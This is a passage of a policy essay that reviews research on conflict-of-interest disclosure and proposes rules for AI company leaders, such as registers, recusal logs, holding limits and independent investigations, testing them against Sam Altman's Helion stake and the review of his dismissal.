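Osborne-Crowley's argument that the media have largely ignored Ann Altman is only partly right. Reuters, Bloomberg and NBC covered major steps in her lawsuit, and New York magazine interviewed her for a 2023 profile of her brother, Sam Altman. But much of the later coverage followed court filings, and the deposition went unreported for more than five weeks. This does not necessarily mean that editors were afraid of Sam Altman, since depositions usually take place in private and a news outlet takes less legal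 risk reporting a court filing than publishing an accusation of its own.

People who make accusations also face legal risks. Altman's countersuit included an abuse-of-process claim, which alleged that his sister had sued him for an improper purpose. Judge Bluestone let the claim proceed because Missouri law can treat filing a lawsuit as an abuse in itself. The Volokh Conspiracy suggests that the result might have been different in other states. The threat of such a countersuit may discourage true accusations against powerful leaders as well as false ones.

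## Whether disclosure works, and proposals to strengthen it

Those who call for more openness about AI company leaders assume that people behave better, or do less damage, when others know their interests. Researchers have tested this assumption in laboratories, in medicine and on the stock market, with mixed results. They have not tested it on AI companies, which are too few for a statistical study.

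### Experiments on disclosed conflicts

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether it helps people to know that their adviser has a conflict of interest. Cain describes the experiment in full in his dissertation of the same title. At Carnegie Mellon University, 147 students played either advisers or estimators. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for accurate guesses, but they saw each jar for only about ten seconds, from three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators a written suggestion.

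In one of the three groups, advisers, like the estimators, earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators in only one of those two groups saw a note about this conflict under the advice. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
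| **Adviser's suggestion** | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| **How far it exceeded the adviser's private estimate** | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| **Estimator's guess** | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| **Size of the estimator's error** | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| **Estimator's earnings** | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers raised their suggestions by another $4, but estimators discounted them by only about $2.50 more. Estimators made larger errors and earned less, though the drop in earnings fell just short of statistical significance.

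Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, give two reasons why advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may expect the listener to discount what they say, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Cain acknowledges a flaw in the coin-jar experiment. Students tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them closer to the truth. He and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four local houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500, those with a secret conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to disclose their conflict suggested $255,394.

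Sunita Sah repeated the house-price experiment in 2019, and her advisers also exaggerated more when they disclosed. But she found little or no support for an effect on the recipients of the advice, according to FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. When she combined her data with the original results, recipients did end up financially worse off with disclosure. The effect on advisers therefore looks solid, though the harm to recipients is less certain.

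Advisers in all these experiments had no way to avoid their conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) let some advisers refuse it. Advisers knew how many dots on a large grid were filled, while the people they advised saw only a small part of the grid. When advisers had no choice about the conflict, disclosure again backfired, raising their average overstatement from 29 dots to 92. When they could choose, 63 per cent accepted the conflict if it would stay secret, but only 33 per cent did if they had to disclose it. Disclosure then reduced the average overstatement from 62 dots to 8 and raised the earnings of the people they advised from $0.71 to $1.73.

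Other researchers have found that disclosure improves advice if listeners can punish bad advisers or learn from experience whom to trust. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. In practice, the right advice is usually less clear, so advisers can believe that the option that pays them best is also best for the client.

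Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure people to follow the adviser's recommendation. In six experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of a conflict could trust the advice less but feel more obliged to follow it, because refusing would deny the adviser a benefit that both now knew about. Cain and Banker add that this pressure weakens when people can decline where the adviser can't see them.

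### Public registers of payments to doctors

American drug and device companies have had to report nearly all their payments to doctors since August 2013, and the government publishes the reports online. Massachusetts's own disclosure law took effect earlier, in 2009. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda's *Let the Sunshine In* (2020) uses insurance claims to compare doctors there with doctors elsewhere. Prescriptions fell in all three drug classes studied (statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics), according to Medical Xpress' *The impact of disclosure laws on prescription patterns* (2020).

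After sunshine laws revealed drug company payments to doctors, prescriptions for brand-name drugs fell most, as lawmakers had hoped, but prescriptions for generics fell too. Manchanda suggested in Medical Xpress' *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments* (2017) that some doctors might be watching themselves so closely that they prescribed too little. A 2026 review, *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, cites an analysis of state registers that found very little switching to generics.

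The evidence on the payments themselves is also mixed. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* (Rhee, Stanic and Ross, 2020) compared surgeons new to disclosure with orthopaedic surgeons, whose payments from makers of hip and knee implants had been public for years. Between 2014 and 2017, the median value of general payments fell by 8.9 per cent relative to the orthopaedic group, but the number of payments rose by 9 per cent. A typical surgeon in either group still received more money in 2017 than in 2014.

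*Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises a 2019 study by Chen and colleagues, who found that in states with public registers, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2017) likewise found that the heaviest prescribers kept receiving high consulting and speaking fees. Disclosure may mostly discourage people who would lose little by giving up the money.

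*US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) cites surveys in which under 5 per cent of adults knew about industry payments to their own doctor or had used the website that lists them. The researchers surveyed 1,388 people in 2014 and again in 2016, using three states that already published payments as a comparison. People's trust in their own doctors fell by 0.56 points on a scale from 5 to 25, whether or not they knew of any payment. The fall is small, but some of it must have affected doctors who had taken no payments.

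In *Act II of the Sunshine Act*, Pham-Kanter (2014) argued that a public register of company payments to doctors reduces companies' influence only if somebody penalises doctors who accept them. She also predicted that companies would underreport payments and turn to non-physician prescribers, whom the law did not then cover. Congress later extended the law to nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

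### Insider deals, misconduct and company results

Studies of listed companies have instead examined whether the things leaders disclose are bad signs. Mark Kohlbeck and Brian Mayhew found in 2010 that US companies reporting related-party transactions had lower market values than similar companies without them. Michael Ryngaert and Shawn Thomas reported in 2012 that deals looked harmless if they began before the other party became an insider, but deals with existing insiders were associated with weaker performance.

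OpenAI's agreements with Helion, the fusion company in which Sam Altman owns about a third, belong to the second kind. He was already OpenAI's chief executive and a large Helion shareholder when the companies signed their first agreement. On this evidence, the fact that he had invested in Helion years earlier does not make the deals low-risk.

Personal misconduct also seems to go with business trouble. In 2018, Brandon Cline, Ralph Walkling and Adam Yore reported that companies lost value and business partners, had lower profit margins, and were more likely to face unrelated government investigations when their executives were accused of such things as affairs, substance abuse or dishonesty. They also found that such scandals were more common at badly governed companies, so poor governance may explain part of the link. Neither group of studies measures anything like safety, and a company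 can do well for its shareholders while risking other people's lives.

### What carries over to AI companies

The dots experiment suggests that disclosure works best on conflicts a leader can avoid. Founders can hardly avoid owning part of their company, so publishing the Anthropic founders' shareholdings is unlikely to change how they judge a model, although it helps outsiders understand their incentives. A duty to publish outside investments could have more effect on leaders' conduct, because an AI executive can usually sell a stake in a supplier or choose not to buy one.

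But disclosure may not deter people who have a lot to gain, as with the doctors who kept taking large payments. Altman might have sold his $3.2 million of Cerebras shares to avoid embarrassment, but his Helion stake, worth over $1.6 billion, gives him a much stronger reason to put up with it.

AI leaders also make decisions in the kind of grey area Cain and Banker describe. No one can say for certain whether OpenAI will need 50 gigawatts of fusion power in 2035, or whether a model needs another month of tests. A leader with a stake in the answer can be sincere and still be biased, and people who read a disclosure of that stake could not tell how biased.

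Directors can respond to a disclosed conflict better than the students in the coin-guessing experiment could, because directors can hire their own experts, demand more evidence and refuse. Junior staff are more like the people in the experiments on the burden of disclosure. The OpenAI employees who assessed Helion already knew what their chief executive stood to gain, and telling them again would not have made it easier to say no. They needed a way to give their opinion without him seeing it.

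Low readership would matter less for disclosures by AI company leaders than it does for the doctors' register. Hundreds of thousands of doctors receive payments, but only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies, and reporters already follow them closely. A single journalist could compare the leaders' holdings with their companies' contracts and publish the findings for everyone else.

### Publishing interests and recusals

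Campaigners have mostly asked for better oversight in general terms. The Tech Oversight Project called for "robust oversight mechanisms" when it announced The OpenAI Files, and the files, as quoted by Nolan, demand that companies hold themselves to "exceptionally high standards". Most of the detailed models for oversight come from government and company law.

A published register of interests could follow the one for British members of parliament, who must declare changes within 28 days. AI company leaders and directors would list their stakes in suppliers, customers, partners and competitors, along with outside posts and loans secured on shares. The register would have to include spouses and family funds, because people tend to move their interests into holdings the rules don't cover. Altman's husband invested in the rocket maker Stoke Space through the couple's family office, and a register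 of only Altman's own holdings might have missed that investment.

The direct cost of a register would be modest, although someone with 400 investments would need help to keep the list current. Leaders would lose some privacy, and start-ups that prefer to keep their investors secret might refuse their money. A more serious objection is that a register could make honest people look corrupt, as Kanter and colleagues' results suggest. Listing only companies that do business or compete with the developer would reduce that risk, and so would publishing what the leader did about each conflict.

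A log of recusals would strengthen disclosure. For each decision in which a leader had an interest, the company would record who proposed it, which discussions the leader joined, who decided and what they chose. There is a partial precedent in the federal government, where nominees for senior posts sign public agreements listing the matters they will stay out of. No prominent group appears to have proposed a full log for AI companies. It would address the main weakness of OpenAI's practice, which is that a recused chief executive can still suggest the deal.

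Such a log could expose negotiations that a company has good reason to keep secret, so the public version would have to leave out prices and appear after a delay. Leaders might also avoid the log by making suggestions informally, such as over dinner. This could keep a hint out of the log, but a company cannot spend $500 million without asking staff to assess the purchase, and any of them could notice that the log was incomplete.

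### Removing the interest

The journalist James Surowiecki, whom Cain quotes, argued in 2002 that Wall Street should give up its conflicts of interest instead of just confessing to them. Mint reports that boards of listed companies typically take this approach to their top executives' outside stakes. An AI developer could cap its leaders' stakes in any company it buys from, at a level such as 1 per cent, and require them to sell any excess or put it in a blind trust, whose trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what they are.

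A blind trust would at first do little about Altman's conflict of interest over Helion, because he would know the trust held his shares until the trustee found a buyer. Selling them would also bring a large tax bill, since company executives, unlike federal officials, cannot postpone capital gains tax when they sell assets to avoid a conflict.

Opponents of such limits can argue that they would drive away founders and investors, who know the industry best, or would push all of a leader's wealth into the AI company and so give the leader more reason to release products quickly. The second argument is stronger. A board could address it by paying leaders in cash or requiring them to put the proceeds into broad funds, though an ambitious executive might refuse the job on those terms.

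### Independent investigators with published findings

OpenAI's review of Altman's dismissal had two weaknesses that a rule could fix. Altman helped negotiate who would oversee the review, and the company published almost nothing about whether the accusations were true.

A stronger rule would require someone outside management to choose the investigators, and the board to promise in advance to publish each allegation with a finding. A state attorney general could choose the investigators at OpenAI, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could at Anthropic. British financial regulators can similarly appoint an outside expert to examine a company at the company's expense.

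Lawyers would object that publication makes witnesses less frank and weakens the company's legal protection. But a board can have one firm establish the facts for publication and another give confidential legal advice. It can also leave out names, although colleagues would probably recognise some witnesses anyway. Publication would be disproportionate for ordinary complaints, so the rule should apply only to serious allegations against the most senior leaders.

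### Regulators and AI statutes

Leaders could instead disclose their interests in confidence to a regulator. In May 2026, Republican attorneys general wrote to the SEC asking it to look into Altman's conflicts. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, also calls on the SEC to get involved. She writes about a little-known Class N share, which lets OpenAI's foundation control the company's board even if it sells its whole 26 per cent stake.

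Leaders could disclose their interests confidentially to a regulator. Disclosure seems to work best when the audience can punish bad behaviour, and a regulator can do that, unlike most newspaper readers. Confidential disclosure would also protect leaders' privacy. But the public would have to trust officials who may be short of staff or friendly with the company. When Elon Musk worked for the government, he filed his interests confidentially, so outsiders could not check whether he stayed out of matters that affected him. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing each year how many conflicts it reviewed and what it required.

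Lawmakers could also write conflict-of-interest rules into AI safety statutes. None of the main state laws does this, although New York will collect information about ownership under its law. No legislator appears to have introduced a detailed version. A statute could bar anyone with a stake in an outside testing company from choosing that company or acting on its results. It could also require an AI company to record the financial interests of whoever approves a model.

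Almost everyone senior enough to approve a model owns shares in the company, so a strict conflict-of-interest rule would disqualify them. A workable rule would let people with ordinary shareholdings approve models but require at least one person without shares to agree. Anthropic's trustees come close to meeting that requirement, but they choose directors and do not approve models, so the company would have to give them, or people like them, a role in approval.

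### The proposals tested on two cases

Two later episodes give a rough idea of what each of these rules would have achieved if OpenAI had adopted them all on 1 December 2023, just after Altman returned, and published the log every quarter. One is his reported proposal that OpenAI put $500 million into Helion. The other is the review of his dismissal, which ended in March 2024 and reportedly produced no written report.

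| Proposal | Helion | The 2024 review |
|---|---|---|
| **Register of interests** | The public learns the size of Altman's stake by the end of 2023, over 28 months before a court heard it | No change |
| **Recusal log** | The board has a record of the proposal at once; the public reads about it within months | Probably no change, since Altman was out of office when he suggested who should investigate |
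| **Limit on holdings** | Altman sells, gets an exemption or leaves | No change |
| **Independent investigation** | No change unless somebody complains | The public and all new directors can read findings by about mid-2024 |
| **Disclosure to a regulator** | Officials know about the stake by the end of 2023 and can ask about deals | Officials may get the findings in March 2024, if the rule covers conduct |
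| **Conflict rule in an AI statute** | Probably no change, since buying electricity is not a decision about a model | No change unless the rule covers false statements about safety |

The register would have helped less with Helion than the dates suggest, because the public already knew that Altman was a major investor. When he left Helion's board in March 2026, he wrote that he would "have a financial interest in Helion so still be recused from negotiations", according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*. The register would have added the size of his stake. It would also have settled simpler questions, such as whether he still chaired the board. Tech Times' *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion* (2026) still described him as chairman in June, three months after he left.

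A quarterly log would have disclosed Altman's investment proposal, but perhaps no sooner than the press did. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that he had made it "recently". If he did so in the first three months of the year, the log would have come out at about the same time as the article. OpenAI turned the investment down, so earlier publicity would not have saved it money. But a log would not depend on an employee taking the risk of talking to a reporter. It would also cover the power agreement that OpenAI did sign, and show who approved it and whether Altman had discussed it with them.

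Of the six, only limiting his holdings could have removed the conflict altogether. It would also have been the hardest for a board to impose in December 2023, days after most of the staff had threatened to leave unless he came back.

An independent investigation would have made the largest difference to the second case. If it had taken six months, twice as long as the actual review, its findings would have appeared about nine months before the Journal described the disputes over safety approvals for GPT-4, and 22 months before The New Yorker reported that the actual review had produced nothing in writing. The directors who joined in March 2024 would not have had to rely on what colleagues told them. The findings might also have cleared Altman of some accusations, giving him something more specific to cite than a statement that his conduct "did not mandate removal".
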